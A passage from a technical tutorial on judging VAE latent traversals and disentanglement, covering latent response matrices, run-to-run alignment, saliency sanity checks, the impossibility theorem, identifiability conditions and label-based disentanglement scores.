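The diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ shows whether the encoder can detect a change in dimension j. If the encoder recovers every value perfectly, the difference is between two independent standard normal values, so its average square is 2 and the factor ½ makes the entry 1. If the encoder cannot detect the change, the entry is 0.

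For a linear decoder with the best possible encoder, the diagonal entry is 1 − σⱼ². This would be 0.9998 for the position dimension from earlier, where σⱼ² = 0.0002, and about 0.10 for the inactive dimension, where σⱼ = 0.95. If a real model's diagonal entries are far below 1 − σⱼ², the encoder and decoder don't match well.

An off-diagonal entry shows whether changing one dimension also changes the re-encoded value of another. The entry should be near zero if the two dimensions are separate. If Mⱼₖ and Mₖⱼ are both clearly above zero and about equal, the two dimensions may jointly encode one factor.

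Rotation is the standard example, with its codes on a ring across two dimensions. If the ring has a radius of √2 and an investigator starts at (1.41, 0), setting the second dimension to 1.41 gives (1.41, 1.41), which is outside the ring. If the decoder draws the nearest angle, 45 degrees, the encoder returns (1, 1). The first dimension has dropped from 1.41 to 1, although the investigator changed only the second. Averaged over the prior, the diagonal entries for such a model are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.29. Even a perfect ring gives fairly small off-diagonal values, so dismissing an entry of 0.3 as noise would be a mistake.

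#### Results on Shapes3D

Leeb and colleagues' main example was a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latent dimensions, trained on Shapes3D. The diagonal entries of the matrix fell into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, which separated inactive dimensions from active ones without labels.

They also calculated a version in which the replacement values come from images that differ in only one known factor, and they derive a causal disentanglement score from it. This version showed that dimensions 16 and 22 together control the colour of the floor. On a plot of these two dimensions, the real codes form ten clusters, one per colour. A traversal of dimension 16 alone can miss some of the colours and cross gaps where there are no real codes.

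In another pair, by contrast, changing dimension 20 strongly affected the re-encoded value of dimension 4, but changing dimension 4 did not affect dimension 20 in the same way. Dimension 20 mainly controls the object's size and, through dimension 4, also affects its shape. Traversing dimension 20 therefore changes the picture as if dimension 4 had moved too, even though dimension 4 stays fixed in the latent code. A measure based only on the encoder had linked dimension 4 to size because the two were correlated.

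One toy example used a VAE with two latent dimensions, trained on 1,024 points from a double helix. A straight line between two codes crossed from one strand to the other twice. In the Shapes3D model, a straight path across dimensions 13 and 14 produced blurry, unrealistic shadows halfway along, while a path that stayed close to the data avoided them.

#### Limits of the method

A small difference between z and h(z) does not prove that z is near real data. A code exactly between two clusters can also return to itself, even though its neighbours move away from it. Leeb and colleagues found this in the double helix, so they also checked whether neighbouring codes move towards a point or away from it. In a traversal, you can do the same check using the steps on either side.

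A large difference may also come from the encoder, which never trained on the decoder's blurry pictures. Decoding and re-encoding the codes of real images gives a baseline. If this moves those codes by 0.1 on average, a shift of 0.1 during a traversal is not meaningful.

The matrix covers one latent dimension at a time, so it is most useful when the factors already line up roughly with the latent dimensions. The experiments used small, mostly synthetic datasets. A GAN has no encoder, so applying the method to a GAN would require training one.

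### The dimension is peculiar to one training run

A finding from one trained model may depend on its random starting weights. Checking this means training the model again and matching the dimensions, because their order changes from run to run, which is usually called label switching. With 15 dimensions there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and each dimension can also be reversed.

The alignment method of Lang and colleagues, which pairs the most similar heatmaps first, is greedy, meaning that it never revises a pair. Suppose the heatmaps of two reference dimensions, A and B, have these correlations with those of another run:

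| | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The method pairs A with 1. This leaves B and 2, whose correlation of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.3 used for digits, so they go into the random matching. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 would give two good matches. The Hungarian algorithm would choose this pairing because it has the highest total correlation, 1.6 instead of 1.0. Lang and colleagues mention the algorithm as an option but don't compare the two methods. They point out that it would still need a threshold, because otherwise it would force matches between uninformative dimensions.

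The paper's best evidence that the alignment works comes from two simulated tables of numbers with 4 and 6 known factors. The model averaged from ten aligned runs had the right number of informative dimensions, and the associations closely matched the true ones. But the factors in these tables affect largely separate columns, while heatmaps of faces overlap much more, which makes matching harder.

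A more reliable way to match dimensions than comparing heatmaps is to encode the same thousand images with both models and correlate the posterior means, ignoring the sign. The horizontal and vertical positions of a Gaussian blob have nearly identical heatmaps, but their posterior means are uncorrelated if the positions vary independently. Agreement should also be measured on different images from those used for matching, because picking the highest of many correlations makes any two runs look more alike than they are.

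Agreement across runs is evidence that a dimension is not an accident of the starting weights, and the evidence is stronger with more runs. If a dimension appears in 5 out of 5 runs, the true proportion of runs that produce it could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 10 out of 10, the lower limit is 74%.

Agreement between runs does not show that a dimension's name is right, because every run uses the same data and loss. In the robot-arm images, the colours of the cube and the table did not vary independently. Ten models could all learn one dimension for both colours, and ten investigators could all call it "cube colour". Disagreement between runs is not conclusive either, because if two factors are equally strong, each run may mix them differently and still represent both.

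### The picture was selected

A published traversal may be the best of many. If a dimension gives a clean row for only 20% of starting images, someone who looks through 20 random images still has a 99% chance of finding at least one clean row. Readers who see only that row can't tell that it is unusual.

Choosing the best training run has a similar effect. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* trained each setting from 10 random starts and selected the best one by a disentanglement score that requires the true factors. This is a legitimate way to tune a model on a benchmark, but it is impossible for photographs without labels. In the paper, the β-VAE averaged 69.7 out of 100 on Shapes3D with a standard error of 3.54, which over ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs should score about 87, well above the new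 method's average of 80.3. Comparing one method's best run with another's average could therefore reverse the result.

The same paper shows a mixed row alongside its clean one, which is more informative than a figure with only clean rows. A good standard is to show every active dimension for at least three images and choose the images with a random seed fixed in advance. The caption should include the number of runs and how the displayed one was chosen.

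### The map reflects the data or the architecture

A heatmap can look meaningful even if the model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the maps. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave practically the same maps throughout, so these could not depend on what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

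A second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The network had learned nothing useful about the images, but several methods still highlighted the digit or garment. Many of the maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, which requires no training.

The choice of similarity measure affected the result. For a method called integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after many layers were randomised, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the same check on a newer type of classifier and found low similarity after randomisation, though one correlation measure gave higher values than another. Variance heatmaps have no sign, so any comparison that uses them is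 worth repeating with signed maps.

A change heatmap is computed from the decoder's output, so it always depends on the decoder to some extent. But its patterns can come from the architecture rather than from training. A convolutional decoder enlarges a small grid into a full picture, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together even when the weights are random. A smooth blob in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the decoder has learned anything.

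The control is to give the decoder fresh random weights, run the same traversal and calculate the same map. The random decoder's output will probably be faint, so the investigator should compare the pattern separately from the strength. Repeating this with 20 random decoders allows a simple statistical test. For each decoder, the investigator might calculate the share of the squared change that falls in the most affected 5% of pixels. If the trained decoder were no different from the random ones, the chance of it having the highest share would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

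Wang and Ponce ran a related control by shuffling BigGAN's trained weights. The shuffled generator responded more evenly to different directions, and its strongest direction had less effect. In the trained generator, later layers amplified the same directions as the first layers. A few directions therefore dominate at least partly because of training. Wang and Ponce did not compare heatmaps, so the corresponding test for a VAE's heatmaps is an adaptation of their control rather than an established result.

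Three cheaper comparisons need no random decoder:

| Compare the heatmap with | A close match suggests that |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation of each pixel over the dataset | The map shows where images vary in general |
| An edge map of the decoded starting picture | The map mostly traces outlines |
| Another dimension's heatmap from the same image | The map depends more on the image than on the dimension |

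For the last comparison, suppose the heatmaps of dimension 3 from two different images have a correlation of 0.4, while those of dimensions 3 and 5 from the same image have one of 0.8. It would then be unwise to name dimension 3 from its heatmap. A heatmap that matches the image's outlines is less of a concern, because real movement also changes mainly the edges. All these correlations should leave out pixels that never change, such as the black border around a digit, because they raise the correlation between any two maps.

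As a counterpart to shuffling the labels, the investigator can shuffle the values at each pixel position separately across all the training images, then train a new VAE. Every pixel keeps its overall distribution but loses its relation to the others, so there are no shared factors left to learn. Dimensions that still have bright, structured heatmaps point to a fault in the procedure.

### Checklist

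- Rank the dimensions by pixel change and by a perceptual distance, and look into large disagreements.
- Repeat each traversal from at least ten random images and report the lowest correlation between heatmaps as well as the median.
- Re-encode every decoded picture and mark the steps where the code does not come back.
- Look for off-diagonal entries in the latent response matrix before interpreting a dimension on its own.
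- Train at least five models, match their dimensions by posterior means, and state in how many runs each dimension appears.
- Show every active dimension, and fix the rule for choosing images and runs before looking at the results.
- Compare the heatmaps with those from 20 untrained decoders and with the dataset's pixel variation.

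## Whether a clean traversal shows that a representation is disentangled

A traversal can pass all of these checks without showing that the model has found the real factors. Tidy heatmaps, in which each dimension changes its own region, don't necessarily mean that each dimension corresponds to one factor, though people often infer this. The inference fails even for a picture described by only two numbers.

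### Two halves, two descriptions

In a hypothetical dataset, the left half of each picture has uniform brightness z₁ and the right half has uniform brightness z₂. Zero is mid-grey, and negative values are darker. z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals.

One model, the halves model, has z₁ and z₂ as its latent variables. Another has overall brightness and contrast:

b₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, b₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

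Its decoder sets the left half to (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and the right half to (b₁ − b₂)/√2. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.2, then b₁ = 0.85 and b₂ = 0.57, and both decoders produce the same picture. The prior density depends only on the sum of the squared latent values, which is 1.04 in both models. The same holds for any other picture, so the two models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities.

Their traversals look quite different:

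| Latent variable raised by 1 | Change in left half | Change in right half |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | +1 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | +1 |
| b₁ (brightness) | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| b₂ (contrast) | +0.71 | −0.71 |

The heatmaps of z₁ and z₂ each cover one half of the picture. The heatmaps of b₁ and b₂ both cover the whole picture, and they are identical unless they show the sign of each pixel's change. Most people would choose the model with z₁ and z₂ as the disentangled one.

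Whether they are right depends on how the pictures were made. If they are photographs of a room with two lamps that each light one half and are set independently, the halves model is disentangled. The room might instead have a dimmer, which changes all the light, and a balance control, which shifts light from one side to the other. If their settings are independent standard normals, the photographs have the same distribution as before. But turning the dimmer up by 1 now raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71, so the halves model is entangled even though its maps are cleanly separated, while the brightness-and-contrast model, whose maps overlap completely, is disentangled.

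Separate regions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disentanglement. The traversals correctly show what each latent variable does in each model, but judging disentanglement also requires information about the room. Two photographs taken just before and after someone turns one control would provide that information, but unrelated photographs cannot.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose z has at least two dimensions, all independent, and a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

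- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z, almost everywhere.

If a decoder g generates images from z, a second decoder that undoes f and then applies g generates the same images from f(z), with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to f(z), and we cannot tell from the images whether the real process used z or f(z).

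The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each component of z by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the dimensions, and it leaves the distribution unchanged because a standard normal is the same in every direction. Locatello and colleagues use the matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a column of numbers whose squares add up to 1. In two dimensions, v = (0.38, 0.92) gives entries of 0.71 and −0.71. Applying this matrix to the two halves gives contrast and overall brightness, with the sign of the brightness reversed.

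Steps 1 and 4 extend the argument to other distributions. Take two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, with values of 0.9 and 0.5, which convert to normal values of 1.28 and 0. The sum and difference of the normal values, each divided by √2, are both 0.91, which converts back to 0.82. If the first factor falls to 0.5, both new values fall from 0.82 to 0.5. Replacing the normal prior with a less symmetrical one is therefore not enough to determine the axes if the decoder can be any function.

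The theorem shows that no single method can recover the factors from images alone for every possible data-generating process. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the result holds even with unlimited data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Choosing the model with the neatest heatmaps doesn't help either, because that favors one kind of decoder when the images are equally compatible with the other kind.

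The theorem does not rule out success on particular data. The second decoder may be so complicated that no ordinary network would learn it, though in the two-halves example it is just as simple as the first. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use labels or other extra information. It does not show how often real models fail, but an experiment in the same paper with more than 12,000 models addresses that question. It applies only to independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

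They conclude that disentanglement requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that this bias must suit the data. The usual reply to the theorem is that real models and data do have such structure. This reply holds only if training favours a particular set of axes and those axes match the real factors of variation in the data.

### Why VAEs favour orthogonal effects

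There is good evidence for the first of these in VAEs. Allen's formula, given earlier, implies that the columns of the decoder Jacobian should be orthogonal. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) had already reached a similar result in a way that makes the cause easier to see.

If column cⱼ of the Jacobian has length ‖cⱼ‖, the noise in the latent code during training adds about

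Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²

to the squared reconstruction error. For active dimensions, the KL penalty on small posterior standard deviations is approximately −Σⱼ ln σⱼ, so a fixed KL budget fixes their product. With two dimensions and a product of k, the smallest possible error is 2k‖c₁‖‖c₂‖.

The best axes are the ones with the smallest product of column lengths. Rotating the latent space changes the two columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product is at least this area and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular.

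Suppose each half of the picture is a single pixel and the left one varies twice as much as the right. The halves model has the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), with a minimum error of 4k. Rotating its latent space by 45 degrees gives the columns (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71), which are not perpendicular, and raises the minimum error to 5k, so training favours the halves model. In the original example, where both halves vary equally, the columns stay perpendicular under any rotation. The minimum error is 2k for both models, so the loss does not favour either.

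The proof simplifies the problem by assuming a clean split between active and inactive dimensions, a decoder that is roughly linear over the width of the noise, and fixed reconstructions from the posterior means. The first assumption is realistic, since the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training in the experiments.

Rolínek and colleagues also measured how far decoders were from having orthogonal columns, with 0 meaning exactly orthogonal. On simple white shapes, a β-VAE scored 0.76, a β-VAE with a full posterior covariance 1.73 and a decoder with random weights 1.86. Runs of the same β-VAE with columns closer to orthogonal tended to be better disentangled. On handwritten digits, however, an ordinary VAE scored 1.59, compared with 2.11 for a random decoder. The pressure towards orthogonality is real, but a trained model can still be far from orthogonal.

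Latent dimensions with perfectly orthogonal effects still won't match the real factors if the factors' own effects aren't orthogonal. Suppose lamp P lights both halves of an image equally and lamp Q lights only the left. Their effects are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. If the lamps' settings are independent standard normals, a linear VAE (one with a linear encoder and decoder) learns one dimension that brightens the left and right halves in the ratio 0.85 to 0.53, and another that brightens the right half while darkening the left. Both traversals would look orderly, but neither dimension corresponds to a lamp.

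### When orthogonal effects identify the factors

Allen shows that orthogonal columns are only one of two conditions for disentanglement. The other is that each column's length may depend only on its own latent variable.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ball on a sports field, whose position can be described by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle from some point. In both descriptions, the two variables have orthogonal effects because they move the ball at right angles to each other. But changing the angle by one degree moves the ball further when it is farther from the point. The angle's column therefore gets longer as the distance grows, so the distance-and-angle description fails Allen's second condition.

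If the real process and the trained decoder both meet the two conditions and produce the same distribution, the factors are unique up to their order and signs. The proof also requires the log density of the images to curve differently in different directions. The two-halves example fails this requirement, because its density falls off equally in every direction.

Allen defines a factor as an independent component of the distribution of the images, and treats a rotation that cannot be detected in the data as irrelevant. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the images, but someone who wants to know whether the room has two lamps or a dimmer needs to know that rotation.

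Simon and colleagues give the most direct recent reply to the impossibility theorem. They prove that a model with orthogonal effects and independent latent variables recovers the real factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, if the real factors also have these properties and at most one of them is normally distributed. (The proof has further technical conditions, one of which excludes structure that appears only when several dimensions change together.)

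Both halves are normal, so this result doesn't apply to them. But if z₁ and z₂ were uniform between −1 and 1, the pictures would fill a square when plotted by these two values. Overall brightness b₁ could reach 1.41 only if both halves were at their brightest, which would force the contrast b₂ to be 0. Brightness and contrast would then be dependent, so only the halves would satisfy both requirements. If the dimmer and balance settings were independent and uniform instead, the pictures would fill a diamond on the same plot, and the same argument would identify brightness and contrast as the controls.

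A second version of the proof also applies to dependent factors if each has a bounded range and every combination of their values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

To test both versions, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows (networks that can be run exactly in reverse) on artificial data with three to nine factors. The ordinary flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The artificial data satisfied the assumptions by construction, so the experiment does not show whether photographs satisfy them.

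They also replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible one. The average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on the white shapes. The β-VAE's scores on Shapes3D varied widely between its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30, but the drop agrees with Allen's comparison of diagonal and full covariances.

Simon and colleagues' proof is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present their work as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem allows any decoder, and orthogonality is the kind of restriction that Locatello and colleagues considered necessary. The disagreement is about whether the factors people care about have orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues make this part of the definition of a factor, so lamps P and Q don't count as factors,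 even though a person can switch each one on alone.

### Anchor features

Other results come closer to the original inference from separate regions, because they start from assumptions about which outputs each factor affects.

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, studied sparse decoders, in which each output depends on only a few latent variables. Their main assumption is that every factor has at least two anchor features, which are outputs that depend on that factor alone and respond to it in the same way. The investigator doesn't need to know the anchors in advance, because two anchors of the same factor vary together more closely than either does with a non-anchor. The investigator can therefore find the anchors from the covariances, then recover each factor up to a rescaling of its values. The factors may be correlated, but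 each one's variance must exceed its covariance with any other.

Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, relaxed some of these conditions. The responses of two anchors may now differ by a constant multiple, and the factors can follow a much wider range of distributions. The data also determine the number of factors and which outputs each one affects. However, an anchor's response must always rise or always fall as the factor increases.

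In the two-lamp room, every pixel on the left is an anchor for z₁ and every pixel on the right is an anchor for z₂, so the assumption justifies choosing the halves model. In the room with the dimmer, no pixel depends on a single control, so the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. But the covariances are the same in both rooms, so an investigator looking for anchors in the data would find them in either case.

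Moran and colleagues' model is also hard to apply to most photographs. They designed it for tables in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as the activity of one gene, and warn that a pixel has no such meaning. The same pixel might show a car in one photograph and the sky in the next. The model is better suited to maps of the ocean or the weather, because each cell always represents the same place.

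### Additive decoders and separate objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that a picture is a sum of simpler pictures, each generated from its own block of latent variables:

g(z) = g₁(block 1) + g₂(block 2) + …

For two balls on a plain background, each block could hold one ball's horizontal and vertical position. If the real process has this form and an additive model reconstructs the images perfectly, the model separates the blocks, even if the factors are dependent and some combinations never occur.

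The individual decoders also have to be sufficiently nonlinear. In the two-halves example, the left half is (b₁ + b₂)/√2, a sum of one term for b₁ and one for b₂. The brightness-and-contrast decoder is therefore additive too, so additivity can't distinguish it from the halves decoder. If the two halves instead contained balls whose heights depended on z₁ and z₂ respectively, the effect of b₁ on a pixel would depend on b₂, and the brightness-and-contrast decoder would no longer be additive.

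The guarantee covers only whole blocks, so a single latent variable within a block could still move its ball diagonally. Additivity also helps with traversals because the decoder can handle some combinations that are absent from the training images. If each ball is high in some training image, but never both at once, an additive decoder can still correctly draw both high.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes the stricter assumption that each object has its own block of latent variables and that, at any given code, each pixel depends on at most one block. That block can change as the objects move, so a pixel doesn't have to show the same object in every image. This is the closest result to a proof that separate regions indicate separate factors, though here too the factors are whole objects.

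A second assumption prevents one block from containing two objects. It uses the rank of the Jacobian, which is the number of independent ways a group of pixels can change. In the two-halves example, each half has rank 1 and the whole picture has rank 2. Because the ranks add up, the halves count as two objects. If both halves followed the same lamp, the whole picture would have rank 1 and the halves would count as one object. Under both assumptions, an invertible model whose decoder keeps the blocks on separate pixels recovers the objects, even if the objects' properties are correlated.

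Both sets of assumptions are plausible for simple scenes and less so for photographs. A shadow that one object casts on another makes the same pixels depend on both objects, which breaks Brady and colleagues' rule. When one object partly hides another, the picture is no longer a plain sum. Lachapelle and colleagues note that commonly used object-based models are not additive either, because they use masks to decide which object each pixel shows.

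### What can be checked on a trained model

Each of these properties can be measured on a trained decoder. The table gives the results for the two models of the two-halves picture, with each latent dimension as its own block.

| Property | Test | Halves model | Brightness-and-contrast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal effects | Multiply two Jacobian columns pixel by pixel and add up the products, which should give 0 | 0 | 0 |
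| Anchor features | Count the dimensions that affect each pixel at any of many codes; every dimension needs at least two pixels with a count of 1 | All pixels have a count of 1 | All pixels have a count of 2 |
| Additivity | Change two dimensions together and subtract both separate changes, which should leave 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjoint pixels | Multiply the absolute effects of two dimensions at each pixel, which should give 0 everywhere | 0 | 0.5 |

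On a real model, these tests have to be repeated at many codes, and small non-zero values are inevitable. Brady and colleagues use a single score that is zero only if no pixel depends on two blocks, and they measure invertibility by reconstruction error. On image data, existing object-based models that did well on both measures were better at recovering the true objects. The tests can therefore be informative when the scenes consist of separate objects.

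But the theorems also require the real process to have the property, and no test of the decoder can establish that. The halves model passes all four tests whether the room has two lamps or a dimmer. To justify assuming that it does, an investigator needs knowledge from outside the model, such as how the camera, the lighting or the simulator works.

The proofs also assume a perfect fit. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee what training on a finite dataset will find.

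### Interactions between dimensions

A traversal moves one dimension at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when two change together. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.5 + 0.1z₁z₂. A traversal of either dimension from the zero code leaves the pixel at 0.5, so both heatmaps are black there. Setting both dimensions to 2 raises the brightness to 0.9.

Starting from real images helps because the other dimension, z₂, is then rarely exactly zero. Raising z₁ brightens the pixel at z₂ = 1 and darkens it at z₂ = −1. The investigator can see this reversal by comparing signed maps from several images, but an average of absolute maps would hide it.

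A direct test decodes four pictures and calculates

Iₚ = gₚ(z + δeⱼ + δeₖ) − gₚ(z + δeⱼ) − gₚ(z + δeₖ) + gₚ(z)

for every pixel. This is what remains of the joint change after subtracting the two separate ones. In the example, with δ = 2, it is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.4. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a decoder is additive exactly when the corresponding second derivatives vanish for all pairs of dimensions in different blocks. Seven active dimensions have 21 pairs, and the test needs 29 pictures per starting image, or 290 for ten images. It can still miss effects that need three dimensions to change at once.

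Separate factors can interact in their effect on pixel values, so an interaction does not prove entanglement. For example, a lamp's strength and a surface's reflectance are separate factors, but the surface's brightness is their product. If the reflectance is 0.2 or 0.4 and the lamp's strength is 1 or 2, the four combinations give brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the interaction is 0.2. Taking logarithms of the pixel values turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction. Lachapelle and colleagues' theory allows such a transformation if the investigator knows which one to use.

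### Correlated factors

Factors in a training set are often correlated, and a model may then merge them. In the two-lamp room, suppose people usually turn both lamps up or down together, so that z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.8. If each half of the image is one pixel, overall brightness has a variance of 1.8 and contrast has a variance of only 0.2.

A linear VAE now learns brightness and contrast, even though the lamps are the real factors. It may keep only one of the two, because in Allen's linear solution the model uses a direction only if the variance of the data along it exceeds βs², where s² is the variance of the pixel noise. If βs² is 0.5, the contrast dimension becomes inactive and only the brightness dimension remains. With uncorrelated lamps, both variances would be 1 and both dimensions would stay active.

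The remaining dimension has a clean traversal in which the whole picture gets brighter, and an investigator would probably call it "lighting". The heatmap doesn't show that it stands for two lamps. A better test is to edit an input picture and see whether the reconstruction preserves the change. If only the left half of the input is brightened by 1, this model brightens both halves of its output by 0.36. A poor reconstruction is a good reason to look for merged factors, though it could also have other causes, since the edited picture is unlike most of the training data.

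Some models handle correlated factors better than others. In one of Moran and colleagues' examples, two factors with a correlation of 0.6 determined seven outputs. An ordinary VAE recovered one factor fairly well but not the other, while their sparse model recovered both. In tests with correlations from 0 to 0.8, the sparse model did better than the VAE throughout, although its performance declined above 0.4.

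No model can separate two factors that always change together. Moran and colleagues give the example of a news archive in which every article about sport also discusses politics, and every article about politics also discusses sport. When the correlation is high but imperfect, examples that help separate the factors are rare. At a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one picture in 1,000 has a left half above 1 and a right half below −1, compared with about one in 40 for independent lamps. A few hundred extra photographs with only one lamp turned up would therefore be more useful than thousands more of the usual photographs.

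## Measuring disentanglement and interpretability by other means

Labels can settle questions that a traversal leaves open. If every photograph of the two-lamp room is labeled with its lamp settings, an investigator can calculate how closely each latent dimension follows each lamp, and so distinguish the halves model from the brightness-and-contrast model. Most photographs have no such labels, but an investigator can still compare training runs, measure how much the heatmaps overlap, or ask people to work with the dimensions.

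| What is available | What to report beside the traversal | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the factors | DCI score and causal disentanglement score | The encoder and the decoder respectively |
| Five or more training runs | Unsupervised disentanglement ranking | Whether the runs agree |
| Change heatmaps only | Separation index for the active dimensions | Whether the dimensions change different pixels |
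| Volunteers | Interactive reconstruction | Whether people can use the dimensions |

### Three scores that use labels

The FactorVAE score takes its name from a variant of the VAE that penalises statistical dependence between latent dimensions. Locatello and colleagues calculate it in five steps, using posterior means as the latent codes:

1. Encode 10,000 images, record the variance of each dimension, and drop any dimension with a variance below 0.05.
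2. Pick one factor, fix it at a random value, and draw 64 images that share this value.
3. Divide each dimension's variance in this batch by its variance over the dataset, and note which dimension has the lowest ratio.
4. Do this for 10,000 batches, and assign each dimension to the factor that most often gave it the lowest ratio.
5. Draw 5,000 new batches. The score is the share in which the dimension with the lowest ratio points to the right factor.

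The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two dimensions that carry the most bits about a factor. The difference between their bit counts is divided by the factor's entropy (the bits needed to specify it), and the results are averaged over all factors. For example, a shape with 32 equally common positions has a position entropy of 5 bits. If dimension 1 carries 4 of those bits and dimension 2 carries 1, the gap for position is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Locatello and colleagues sort each dimension's values into 20 bins, which limits a dimension to 4.3 bits, so even a perfect dimension would score only 0.86 for position.

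DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and the first of these is the relevant one here. For each factor, a set of decision trees learns to predict the factor from all the latent dimensions. The trees also give the importance of each dimension for the prediction. Suppose the result is this table:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Size | 0.2 | 0.8 |

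The column for dimension 1 adds up to 1.1, so position has a share of 0.82 and size a share of 0.18. The entropy of these shares is 0.68 bits, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.32. For dimension 2, the shares are 0.11 and 0.89, the entropy is 0.50 and the result is 0.50. The score weights each dimension by its part of the table's total:

0.55 × 0.32 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.40.

With more than two factors, the logarithm's base is the number of factors, which keeps the entropy between 0 and 1. A score of 0.40 looks low for a model in which each dimension mostly follows one factor, so it helps to print the table with the score.

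The three scores can differ sharply for the same model. If the latent space of the halves model is rotated by 30 degrees, raising the first dimension by 1 brightens the left half by 0.87 and the right half by 0.5, so a traversal visibly changes both halves. But when the left lamp is fixed, the first dimension has a variance of 0.25 and the second 0.75, so the first always has the lowest ratio and the FactorVAE score is 100%, as it is for any rotation below 45 degrees. If the importance weights follow the same shares of variance, the DCI score is 0.19.

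Unlike the other two scores, the MIG penalises a model for splitting one factor across two dimensions. If a model represents rotation by a sine and a cosine, two dimensions carry about the same amount of information about the angle, so the gap for rotation is near zero even though neither dimension mixes rotation with anything else.

All three scores also depend on which factors are chosen as labels. The halves model has a DCI score of 1 if the labels are the settings of two lamps and 0 if they are the settings of a dimmer and a balance control. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, using the example of colour, which people can describe equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learned one description would score lower if the labels used the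 other.

### Testing the decoder as well

The FactorVAE score, the MIG and the DCI score use only the encoder. Replacing the decoder with an untrained one would ruin every traversal but leave these scores unchanged. The scores can therefore support the claim that a dimension tracks an object's size in real images, while a traversal tests whether changing that dimension changes the object's size in the generated image.

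The causal disentanglement score of Leeb and colleagues tests the second claim. It uses the version of their latent response matrix in which replacement values come from images that differ in a single factor. The entry M* for a factor and a dimension measures how much the dimension's re-encoded value changes. The score is

(sum over dimensions of the largest M* in each column) / (sum of all M*),

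rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0. If the table above contained these numbers, the score would be (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85, which becomes 0.70 after rescaling.

Leeb and colleagues compared the scores on eight β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D. With 24 latent dimensions, the causal score rose from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.78 at β = 8, while the DCI score rose from 0.49 to 0.73 and the MIG from 0.09 to 0.20. The DCI score was lower than the causal score for every model. They suggest that it counts correlations without a causal effect, such as the one between dimension 4 and the object's size. That may be part of the reason, but the formulas also differ. The same table of numbers gives 0.40 with the DCI formula and 0.70 with the causal one, so a lower DCI score is not by itself evidence of spurious correlations. Comparing the tables behind the two scores entry by entry is a better way to find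 such correlations.

The causal score still relies on the encoder to process the decoded pictures. It also doesn't penalize missing factors, so a model with one clean dimension and nothing else would score 1.

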